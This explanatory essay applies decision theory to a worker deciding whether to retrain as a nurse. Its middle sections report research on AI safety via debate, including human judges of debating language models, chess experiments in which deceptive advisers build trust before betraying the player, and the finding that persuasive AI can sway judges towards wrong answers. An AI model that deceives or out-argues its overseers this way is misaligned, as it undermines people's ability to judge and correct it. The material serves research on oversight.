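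Making advisers compete may avoid the need for random choice. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more advisers share a fixed total score, so one gains only what another loses, and the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both of the office worker's advisers know the true chances. If one says 40% for changing employer, the worker still uses the other's honest 80% and changes employer, and the liar's expected penalty is 0.16 larger than the rival's. If one exaggerates retraining to 95%, the worker retrains, and the liar's expected penalty is larger by (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625. Neither adviser can gain by misleading the worker, provided both know the same things and care only about their scores. A large enough payment from the college would therefore still tempt one of them.

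In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier designed scoring rules for experts who do have such a stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, his method compensates experts for what they lose when the decision-maker takes an option they like less. But in his model the decision does not affect the event the expert predicts, whereas a careers adviser predicts how someone's life will go, which depends a great deal on the decision.

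### Paying for a good recommendation

The worker may need only an honest recommendation, not a forecast for every option. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments reward honest recommendations when the recipient always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's result. They prove that, apart from some special cases, the payments must work like shares in the recipient's success. The adviser can receive the shares as a gift or buy them at prices that rise with the number bought.

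Suppose a full share pays £1,000 if the decade is good and nothing otherwise. The adviser can buy any fraction of one share, and the price rate rises steadily with the amount already bought. After buying a fraction m, the adviser pays at a rate of £1,000 × m for the next sliver, so the total cost is £1,000 × m²/2. If the recommended option has a chance q of success, the expected profit is

£1,000 × (mq − m²/2) = £1,000 × (q² − (m − q)²)/2.

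The profit is highest when m = q, so the amount the adviser buys reveals the chance they believe in. At that point it equals £500 × q², which increases with q, so the adviser also wants to recommend the option with the best chance. For an adviser who believes in chances of 80% and 70%, the expected profits are:

| Recommendation | Fraction bought | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Change employer | 0.8 | £320 |
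| Change employer | 0.4 | £240 |
| Retrain | 0.7 | £245 |
| Retrain | 0.8 | £240 |

This works without anyone taking an option that looks worse, but the worker learns from the purchase only how good the adviser thinks the recommended option is, not how good the others are or how close the decision was. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scheme cannot also reward the adviser for honestly describing anything else about the outcome, such as how widely it might vary, because the adviser would then have a reason to recommend options that are easy to describe.

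Outside interests can still outweigh the shares. If the nursing college pays the adviser £100 for each recruit, recommending retraining is worth £345 to the adviser, who will therefore recommend it. Raising the value of a full share above about £1,333 would restore the incentive to be honest. With several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that in general none of them can be allowed to profit from the recipient's failure, because an adviser who had bet against the worker would have a reason to recommend something bad.

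The payout from the shares must also depend on the right measure. A share of the worker's income would be easy to arrange, but the adviser would then recommend well-paid jobs. If the payout depends on how satisfied the worker says they are, the adviser can profit from encouraging phone calls and articles, which can raise reported satisfaction in any job. Even a perfect payment scheme only makes the adviser recommend what they believe is best, so an adviser with mistaken beliefs about nursing will sincerely recommend the wrong career and lose money on it.

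### Estimating an untried rule from old records

A careers service could check its advisers' beliefs against its past cases. Suppose it is considering a new rule under which advisers would recommend retraining to people who have cared for a sick relative and a change of employer to everyone else. The service has never used this rule, but some past clients got the same advice they would have got under it.

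Joachims, London and colleagues, in *Recommendations as treatments*, explain how to use such records. They write about software that recommends things like films, and the same method works for any adviser who chose partly at random with known probabilities. For each past client i, let xᵢ be what the adviser knew about them, aᵢ the option recommended and rᵢ the result. Let π₀ be the probability that the old adviser would recommend that option to such a person, and π the probability under the new rule. The estimated average result of the new rule over n clients is

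(1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

Clients get zero weight if the new rule would have advised them differently. The others get more weight the rarer their advice was among similar clients, because they also represent those who were told something else. This weighting uses the same division by a probability that corrected the adviser's score.

Suppose the service has records of 1,000 workers who all followed the advice they got, and half of them had been carers. The old adviser recommended retraining to 10% of the carers and 60% of the others:

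| Workers | Number | Good decades | Weight under the new rule | Weighted good decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers who retrained | 50 | 45 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 450 |
| Carers who changed employer | 450 | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| Others who retrained | 300 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Others who changed employer | 200 | 100 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 250 |

The weighted total is 700 out of 1,000, so an estimated 70% of workers would have a good decade under the new rule, compared with the 37% who did under the old advice. An unweighted average over the 250 workers whose advice matched the new rule would give 145 / 250 = 58%, which is too low because the old adviser sent so few carers into nursing.

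The estimate is right on average only if the probabilities are correct. Software can record the probability of each recommendation, but a human adviser rarely knows theirs, so the service would have to work it out from the records. Suppose the old adviser noticed who had a bad back and steered those people away from nursing, but didn't write this down. The 50 carers who retrained would then be unusually fit, and with a weight of ten each, they would make the new rule look better than it is.

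Rare recommendations can also make the estimate depend heavily on one person. If the old adviser had recommended retraining to just one carer in 500, that carer would get a weight of 500. The estimate for the new rule would be 75% if their decade was good and 25% if it was bad. Joachims and colleagues describe remedies such as capping the weights, leaving out cases with very small probabilities, or combining the method with a model that predicts the results. These make the estimate steadier but usually bias it. With a cap of 50, for example, the one carer would add at most 5 percentage points to the estimate, even though carers make up half of the workers.

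If the old adviser never recommended retraining to a carer, weighting the records cannot make up for the missing outcomes. The formula would give 25%, because it would count the other workers' good decades and none for the carers. The true figure could be anywhere from 25%, if every carer would have failed as a nurse, to 75%, if every carer would have done well. More records from the same adviser would not narrow that range. An adviser who always recommends the option they think best leaves this gap for every kind of client, because the records show results for only that option.

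## Checking the reasons and the forecasts behind a recommendation

Even if an adviser's records contain no results for the option a worker wants to compare with retraining, the worker can ask why the adviser thinks retraining is best. The answer will include claims about the worker, the nursing course and the local hospitals, some of which anyone can look up. The worker can also ask what the adviser expects to happen in the first year, then check whether it happens.

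### What the nursing advice rests on

Suppose the adviser gives these reasons: the worker liked caring for their father, can get onto the course and afford it, and would find the job useful in a way that office work isn't. The table breaks the case into parts and gives the earliest time at which the worker could check each one:

| Part of the case for retraining | When the worker can check it | How |
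|---|---|---|
| The college would admit the worker | Before choosing | Ask the college |
| The worker can live on a student's income | Before choosing | Add up bills and savings |
| Local hospitals need nurses | Before choosing, for now | Look at vacancies |
| The worker likes caring for sick people | Before choosing, in part | Ask relatives, shadow a nurse for a week |
| The list leaves out no better option | Before choosing, in part | Have someone try to name one |
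| The worker will pass the first-year exams | Within a year, if they retrain | Wait for the results |
| They will still want to be a nurse after their first hospital placement | Within a year, if they retrain | Ask them then |
| The next ten years will average at least 7 | After ten years, if they retrain | Survey the worker |
| Nursing, and not something else, will have made those years good | Never for this worker | Trials give only an average for similar people |
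| Changing employer would have been no better | Never | – |

If no college will admit the worker, retraining isn't an option and the advice is wrong. But the advice can still be right when one of the reasons for it is wrong. Even if the worker hated looking after their father, nursing could be best because it is secure. However, an adviser who finds a new reason each time an old one fails can defend any recommendation, so the worker should get the reasons in writing before checking them.

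Suppose that the case needs four claims the worker can check, each with a 90% chance of being true, and one they can't, the comparison with the other employer, which has a 60% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that the whole case holds is

0.9⁴ × 0.6 = 0.39.

This rises to its maximum of 0.6 if all four checks succeed. If any check fails, it drops to zero, and the adviser needs a different case.

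Early milestones work in a similar way. If an adviser gives the worker a 90% chance of passing the first-year exams, a careers service can score that forecast in a year instead of ten. The adviser should also say beforehand which results would count against nursing, because otherwise they can explain away a miserable first placement by saying that everyone finds it hard at first. These milestones test only the option taken, but the worker can learn something about the other job with little effort by applying for it before resigning, meeting the manager and seeing what salary the firm offers.

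### A second adviser who looks for mistakes

The worker may not know which claims to doubt or which options are missing. The worker could hire a second adviser and pay them only for naming a better alternative or showing that one of the first adviser's steps is false.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an arrangement like this for training AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave more true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum.

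"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says "Alaska", and a person who hears only that cannot tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have picked Bali after Bob's opening without knowing about the passport, or Alaska after Alice's reply without knowing about the faster service.

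Irving and colleagues write a two-step debate about a question q as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

This means that there is an answer x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. The claim "X is best for you" has the same form, because X must be at least as good as every alternative. A lone adviser supplies only x, but a rival has a reason to search for a y that defeats it. Suppose Alice recommends a destination and Bob replies with another, so the judge compares only two even if there are thousands to choose from. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly and Bob can find the best one, Alice can win only by naming the best one herself.

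In the office worker's case, the hard part is ranking two options correctly. A debate helps if it leads to a point the judge can settle, such as how long the passport office takes. Irving and colleagues warn that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin. In their small experiment, the judge had evidence it could rely on. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and they made their case by revealing single pixels, which they could not fake. The judge saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

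A letter from the college or a payslip from the other employer could settle a debate between two advisers about nursing. But if they disagree about whether the worker would have been happier at that employer, they will never find out who is right.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

Researchers have mostly tested debate on factual questions, where they know the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements from people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). Some then read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Others questioned a single copy that defended only one statement.

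People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no clear change. The debate readers had more room to improve because they started lower. After the debate, they still chose the false statement about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a related claim that was not debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

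*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate more accurately after a debate (70.1% correct) than with a single adviser. People who rely on one adviser may even become less accurate as the adviser gets better at arguing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which language models argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and judged less accurately with them.

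A second adviser doesn't always help. Carro and colleagues, in their survey of earlier experiments, report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such text, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. So a rival careers adviser is most useful if they can show the worker something about nursing or office jobs that the worker doesn't already know.

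A worker might also want an AI assistant to do the judging. Carro and colleagues tried this with several language models, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance.

### Chess players with good and bad advisers

Chess allows a closer test of advice about what to do, because a strong engine can show afterwards whether the advice was right.

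*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon. For each of a series of positions, the players chose which of four numbers correctly described who was ahead and by how much. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. Both advisers were trying to answer correctly. One was an International Master who got 75% right, and the other was a casual player who got 15% right, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

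With the master's answers, the weaker half of the players improved from 32.9% correct to 42.5%, and the stronger half from 41.2% to 50.8%. Both groups would have reached about 63% if they had followed the master whenever doing so helped on average. When weaker players disagreed with an answer they knew came from the master, they still kept their own answer 47% of the time. When players didn't know which adviser they had, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The advisers gave no reasons for their answers, so players could check them only against their own view of the position.

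Amateur experiments have also let advisers give reasons and deliberately lie. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a weak player called Alex played a computer with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make him lose. Alex won. Every move he made had the support of at least one adviser, and he focused on judging the moves rather than working out who was lying. This was the right approach, because by the end he was 70% sure that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

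That deceiver had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, and planned to betray Alex later. At one point he invented a danger to Alex's queen to scare him away from what looked like the best move. The engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Everyone was suspicious when the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) anticipates this difficulty. Perfect play can look bizarre to people, and a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can.

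A second game had a larger gap in skill. The player, who was new to chess, followed a deceiver's advice to capture a rook, which the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder, and then lost. He was also short of time and confused about chess notation, so we can infer little from two games about how often deceivers succeed.

*AI debate*, an online challenge by another chess player, shows how cross-examination can fail. The organiser answered questions as two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive. After questioning both, a participant chose the pawn move the deceptive adviser recommended, with about 75% confidence. A chess engine put White roughly two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and two pawns behind after the deceptive adviser's. The participant never asked the honest adviser about the reply that refuted the deceptive adviser's move, and the honest adviser could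 not raise it because the rules barred the advisers from responding to each other.

The organiser did let the advisers rebut each other in a different position, and all three readers who gave a clear answer still preferred the deceiver's move. One of them had leaned towards the honest adviser but lost trust in it because its main line ran too many moves ahead for him to follow. The two moves were close in strength, and the organiser conceded he had chosen a poor position for the test.

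Which advice is best may also depend on how well the player will continue. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), an AI system could advise players on only some of their moves. Advice that accounted for how the player was likely to continue led to better results than advice based on perfect play, especially for players of low and middling skill. Similarly, a second careers adviser could object that retraining is best only for someone who would stick with it through three winters of night shifts.

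### When the more persuasive adviser is wrong

An adviser rewarded for winning arguments may learn to win even when it is wrong. Irving and colleagues rest their debate proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments are needed to test whether this holds in any given setting. A lie can be short ("that hospital is about to close"), while refuting it may take a page of figures that the worker can't follow.

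AI systems make this more pressing because they have become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results do not show that the AI was wrong more often. But if a skilled persuader can move people towards either side, its success is weak evidence about which side is right.

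Some numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the worker begins by thinking it equally likely that retraining is or isn't best. A rival adviser convinces them that something else is better in 60% of cases where the original advice was wrong and in 10% of cases where it was right. If the rival succeeds, the chance that retraining is best falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.14.

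If the rival fails, the chance that the advice is right rises to 69%. But if the rival were persuasive enough to succeed in 60% of cases whether the advice was right or wrong, the chance would stay at 50% after either outcome, so the worker would learn nothing from the debate.

Discussion among judges may not protect them. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judges who had been right were more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

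The worker can partly protect themselves by changing course only for objections they can verify. They can check "You missed the job of medical secretary, and here is the advertisement" no matter who says it, but they can't check "You aren't really a caring person", however well the rival argues it. With this rule, the worker will disregard some true objections that are hard to prove, and the two lives will be no easier to compare.

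### Simulated futures

Another approach is to simulate the alternatives and let the worker look at them. A "digital twin" is a virtual replica of a person that predicts how, for example, their health would develop under different choices. An accurate enough twin would come close to the ideal replay, so it matters what its makers have checked it against.

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) built a health-coaching system around a model trained on fitness-tracker data from about 97,000 people. The model forecasts a person's measurements several weeks ahead, given how much they walk, sleep and exercise. The system uses these forecasts to simulate different habits and estimate how each would change the person's "health age", a score based on things like resting heart rate and daily steps. A language model then turns the most promising and feasible changes into a 12-week plan.

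When the researchers checked the forecasts against real data, the model accounted for about 66% of the variation in the measurements (R² = 0.664). Adding the health-age score to age, sex and body mass index also improved predictions of later diabetes and heart disease diagnoses.

But these tests cover only the habits people had, so they don't check the forecasts for other habits. People may walk more in weeks when they already feel well, and a model trained on such data could overestimate how much walking helps.

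Five lifestyle coaches compared plans that used the simulations with plans based on the person's tracker history alone, without knowing which was which, and preferred the simulation-based plans 71.4% of the time. Five doctors judged exercise limits safe in 99.2% of ratings of the simulation-based plans and 97.6% of ratings of the others. Automated raters using a set rubric also favoured the simulation-based plans. Nobody followed the plans, so Lee and colleagues don't yet know whether they improve anyone's health.

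Expert ratings can be a poor substitute for such results. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared highly upvoted replies to 50 posts on a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice rated the replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI replies, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would bring the most long-term benefit. GPT-4o also scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure.

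"Long-term benefit" here is the raters' guess, because Kumar and colleagues did not follow up with the people who had asked for help. UK researchers did follow up with people who had discussed their problems with GPT-4o, and found no more improvement in well-being than among people who had chatted with it about hobbies. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different topics and instructions, but experts can evidently rate advice highly even when it has no measurable benefit.

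Some systems let people talk to a simulated version of themselves. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* describes an experiment with nearly 200 people facing a difficult decision. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT and his colleagues aged each person's photograph by 30 years, animated it, and had a language model speak as that future self, with invented memories. Someone deciding between medicine and engineering might meet themselves as a doctor, an engineer, and a professor of bioengineering, a career the AI suggested.

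Of the people who met all three, 20% said they would choose the AI's suggestion. Fewer than 3% of those who had only imagined their future said they would take a path they had not previously considered. If the four groups were equal in size, 20% is only about ten people, and the researchers don't know whether anyone acted on their choice. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, objects that an option may attract people just because it is new.

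The avatars may help find options that the worker and the adviser have missed. They provide no evidence about how those options would turn out, because the team deliberately made every future positive. An avatar of the worker as a nurse would look just as contented if nursing were a terrible choice. The advice may also depend on irrelevant assumptions about the person. Science News reports preliminary research in which a chatbot told hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks.

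### How far anyone can forecast a life

Predicting the worker's next ten years would be much harder than predicting someone's pulse over the next few weeks. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict what happens to people over several years, and its results appear in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The 160 teams were given data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction from the family home and whether a parent had lost their job.

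The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple four-variable model. The teams generally had trouble predicting the same families, which suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much with the same data.

Suppose a forecast of the worker's satisfaction were as good as the best of these, with an R² of 0.2. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of one point across similar workers, the typical error is still

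√(1 − 0.2) = 0.89 points.

To choose between nursing and the other employer, the worker needs the difference between two forecasts. Some errors will cancel, because a divorce or an illness could lower both scores. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the typical error in the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × (1 − r)).

Even with a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.4 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two jobs. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because no worker has both outcomes.

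Later models have used far richer records. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on Danish registers that list people's jobs, incomes, addresses and medical visits day by day. It predicted which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years more accurately than existing methods. A future quarrel with a manager would be harder to predict, because it leaves no trail in the records beforehand as a serious illness does. The model also predicts what will happen to people on their current path, and further evidence would be needed to show what would happen if they changed jobs.

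Advice can be useful even when forecasts of individual lives are poor, because on the before-the-fact reading the adviser only has to get the averages right. A rough forecast can also be enough to reject an option. If the worker has a 5% chance of passing the nursing course, or can't pay the rent while studying, an error of a few points in the estimate makes no difference. If they would pass easily, could pay the rent and liked the week on the ward, no available check rules out retraining, but the other employer might still have been 0.3 points better.

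## How to decide when the claim stays unconfirmed

The worker has to choose even though nobody can show that retraining is best. They can still act sensibly on a claim that needs less proof.

Checking "retraining beats your present course" takes one comparison instead of one for every alternative. That comparison is also one of the easier ones to forecast, because the worker knows the present job well. In the first of the worker's two worlds, this claim was true even though "best for you" was false, and a worker who acted on it would have gained 0.7 points.

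The claim "retraining is good enough" can be checked without comparing retraining to the alternatives. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) argued that people cannot do the calculations needed to find the best option. He suggested that they set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that meets it, which is now called satisficing. His example is a house seller who will accept any price above $15,000. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon notes that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

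Satisficing also saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried. Someone with several aims can also set a minimum for each. A worker can insist on a certain income and a certain amount of sleep without deciding how much sleep a pound is worth.

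It is hard to know where to set the level. Suppose the worker will get three job offers, one a month, each equally likely to be worth 4, 6 or 8, and must take the last if they refuse the others. The last offer is worth 6 on average, so in the second month they should refuse a 4 and accept an 8, while a 6 is as good as waiting. Someone who reaches the second month can therefore expect (6 + 6 + 8)/3 = 6.7 on average, so in the first month they should accept only an 8. Simon derives the general rule for the house seller and points out that applying it requires almost complete information about future offers. Without that information, people set the level high at first and adjust it as offers come in.

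Satisficing also gives an advantage to whoever speaks first. With a level of 6.5, nursing and the other employer both pass, so the worker takes whichever an adviser mentions first.

### Keeping the largest regret small

Another claim limits how far wrong the worker can go: "retraining will never leave you much worse off than the alternatives". The shortfall is the regret that learning theorists measure, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calculates it separately for each possible state of the world. In the notation used for the adviser's claim, the regret of x in state s is

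max U(a, s) − U(x, s),

where the maximum is over every available a. "X is best for you", read after the fact, says that this number is zero in the state that actually holds. The weaker claim says that it is small in every state the worker thinks possible.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose nursing either suits the worker or doesn't, and leave out the other employer. The worker can retrain, stay, or take an evening course first and then decide. The scores are out of 10, with the regrets beside them:

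| Option | Score if nursing suits | Score if it does not | Regret if it suits | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Evening course first | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the course. The course is not best in either state, so "it is best for you" will turn out to be false whichever state occurs. But if the table is right, the course is never more than 2 points short of the best option. Simon noticed that people look for options like this. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem did not allow.

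Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the option with the best worst score, which here is staying. But a disaster that no option prevents can determine its choice. Suppose there is a third state in which the worker falls seriously ill, and retraining scores 1.2 there while the other options score 1.0. Maximin now picks retraining, the riskiest option, because it scores 0.2 points more in that state. The largest regrets remain 3, 5 and 2, so minimax regret makes the same choice as before. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason to prefer minimax regret, which Britain's National Grid has used to choose which network projects to start.

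### When an extra option changes the choice

Now suppose someone mentions accountancy. It would score 3 for a worker whom nursing suits and 10 for one whom it doesn't. The best score in the second state rises from 5 to 10, so the regrets change:

| Option | Regret if nursing suits | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain as a nurse | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evening course first | 2 | 6 | 6 |
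| Retrain as an accountant | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Under the rule, the worker should now stay. Nobody is going to become an accountant, and neither staying nor the course has changed, yet the choice between them has reversed. Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. The rule is also open to manipulation, since an employer who wants to keep the worker need only mention accountancy. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option with suitable scores can make the rule select any existing option that is the sole best in at least one state.

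Manski answers that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must ignore such options. The important question is whether the worker ends up worse off, and when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. Adding an option also can't change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in every state, because the best scores stay the same and so do the regrets. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the rule is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people switch to an option after seeing a clearly inferior version of it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on this weaker condition while granting that the rule fails the stronger one.

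The reply is a good defence of the claim that an option is never far from the best. If accountancy could score 10, the evening course could leave the worker 6 points short, and they should know that. It is a weaker defence of the switch to staying, because the worker still has the same two options to compare. A sensible precaution is to remove each unchosen option in turn and check whether the choice stays the same. Another is to measure regret against the median option instead of the best, which Anderson and Zachary find harder to manipulate. By that measure, the evening course wins in this example with or without accountancy.

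Minimax regret cannot fully avoid depending on irrelevant options. Anderson and Zachary show that any rule that ranks options by their regrets in a regular way and ignores irrelevant options amounts to assigning probabilities to the states and minimising the expected loss. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, so it recommends the evening course even to someone with a 95% chance of thriving as a nurse, who would average 9.6 by retraining at once and 7.8 by taking the course.

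### How much trust the advice needs

Suppose, then, that the worker can put a rough probability p on nursing suiting them, and that the choice is between retraining and staying. If it suits them, they gain 10 − 5 = 5 points by retraining. If it doesn't, they lose 5 − 2 = 3. Retraining is better on average when

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss > 0,

which rearranges to

p > loss / (gain + loss) = 3 / (5 + 3) = 3/8.

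So the worker can reasonably follow advice that is more likely to be wrong than right. Doctors have a version of this formula for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(B + H), the same expression.

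The 3/8 threshold applies to the chance that this particular advice is right, given everything the worker knows, including how the adviser behaves. Suppose nursing suits one office worker in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. The threshold is odds of 3 to 5, so the recommendation has to multiply the odds by at least 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. If the adviser says "retrain" to 80% of the people nursing suits and 20% of the others, the recommendation multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 50%, so the worker should retrain. If the adviser instead says it to 60% of the others, perhaps because the college pays for recruits, the factor is only 1.33 and the chance is 25%. The worker should then stay, even though the adviser still recommends retraining to 80% of the people nursing suits.

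The threshold rises when the worker can't undo the loss. The 2 in the table assumes that someone who hates nursing can find another office job after a few bad years. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

| What happens if nursing does not suit | Score | Loss compared with staying | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has kept the old job open | 4 | 1 | 1/6 (17%) |
| The worker finds another office job eventually | 2 | 3 | 3/8 (38%) |
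| The worker has large debts and no way back | 0 | 5 | 1/2 (50%) |

A letter from the firm promising the old job back would therefore help the decision as much as a lot of evidence about nursing. For a true trap, such as the locked door, the loss may be so large that almost no adviser is trustworthy enough to justify the risk.

The worker may also mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, and Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weight harms accordingly. If each point lost counts double, the threshold becomes 6/(5 + 6), or 55%. At even odds this worker would stay, giving up a point on average for safety. This preference is legitimate, but the worker should apply it only once. Someone who lowers the 10 to 7 because "it may not work out", and then allows for the chance that it won't, has counted the same risk twice and raised the threshold from 38% to 60%.

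The formula still needs estimates of the gain and the loss, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that these have to come from groups of other people.

Passing the threshold shows only that retraining beats staying. The evening course averages 4 + 4p, so staying is best when p is below 1/4, the course is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and retraining is best above 1/2. At 45%, for example, the course averages 5.8, retraining 5.6 and staying 5.0. Medicine has the same three zones. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability at which a doctor should start testing and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without a test.

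### The value of finding out first

The course can be the better choice because it lets the worker learn something before giving up the office job. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about wild land. Building on the land cannot be undone, and nobody yet knows how much it is worth if left wild. Preserving it for now keeps both options open until more is known. Comparing the average value of building with the average value of preserving the land for ever ignores this benefit, so it undervalues waiting.

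Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the missing amount as

option value = E[max] − max E.

The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result of picking whichever option has the better average now. Suppose the worker is equally likely to be suited or unsuited to nursing. If they choose today, they should retrain, which averages (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If they could find out first, they would retrain if nursing suits them and stay if it doesn't, which averages (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. The option value is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

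The evening course provides this information, but it scores 8 instead of 10 if nursing suits the worker, because they start the new career later. If nursing doesn't suit them, it scores 4 instead of 5, because they have spent money and evenings on training they won't use.

| Chance that nursing suits | Best average if choosing now | Average if finding out first | Option value | Average cost of the course |
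|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 (stay) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 37.5% | 5.0 (retrain or stay) | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.0 (retrain) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 8.4 (retrain) | 9.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The option value is highest at 3/8, where the worker has the least reason to prefer either option. Towards either end of the table, finding out would rarely change the decision, so the course costs more than it is worth.

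The calculation assumes no dislike of risk. Before costs, the option value can't be negative, because a person who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. But Fisher stresses that postponing has value only if the decision-maker learns from it, and the worker would learn nothing about nursing from another year at the same desk. Irreversibility matters too, because if the worker could try nursing and return to the old job with nothing lost, they could find out by retraining.

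This suggests committing in stages, starting with small, informative steps. The worker might shadow a nurse for a week, then take the course, then ask for unpaid leave, and resign only after a hospital placement. Simon proposes judging each step by its immediate benefit and by the position it leaves the person in for later choices. He also remarks that a creature "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", so a step is also useful for what it reveals about the worker's tastes.

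Option value can be easy to exaggerate. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had a considerably smaller effect than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. For the worker, too, option value may matter less than whether a nurse's life would really score 10.

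### When a trial misleads or comes too late

The table assumes that the course reveals for certain whether nursing suits the worker. A real one might teach anatomy to tired people in a classroom, with no patients and no night shifts. Suppose it encourages 80% of those whom nursing suits and 30% of those whom it doesn't, and everyone does as it suggests. A suited worker scores 8 if they go on and 4 if they wrongly give up, which averages 7.2. An unsuited worker scores 4 if they stop and, say, 1 if they go on, which averages 3.1. With a 3/8 chance that nursing suits, the course is now worth

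3/8 × 7.2 + 5/8 × 3.1 = 4.6,

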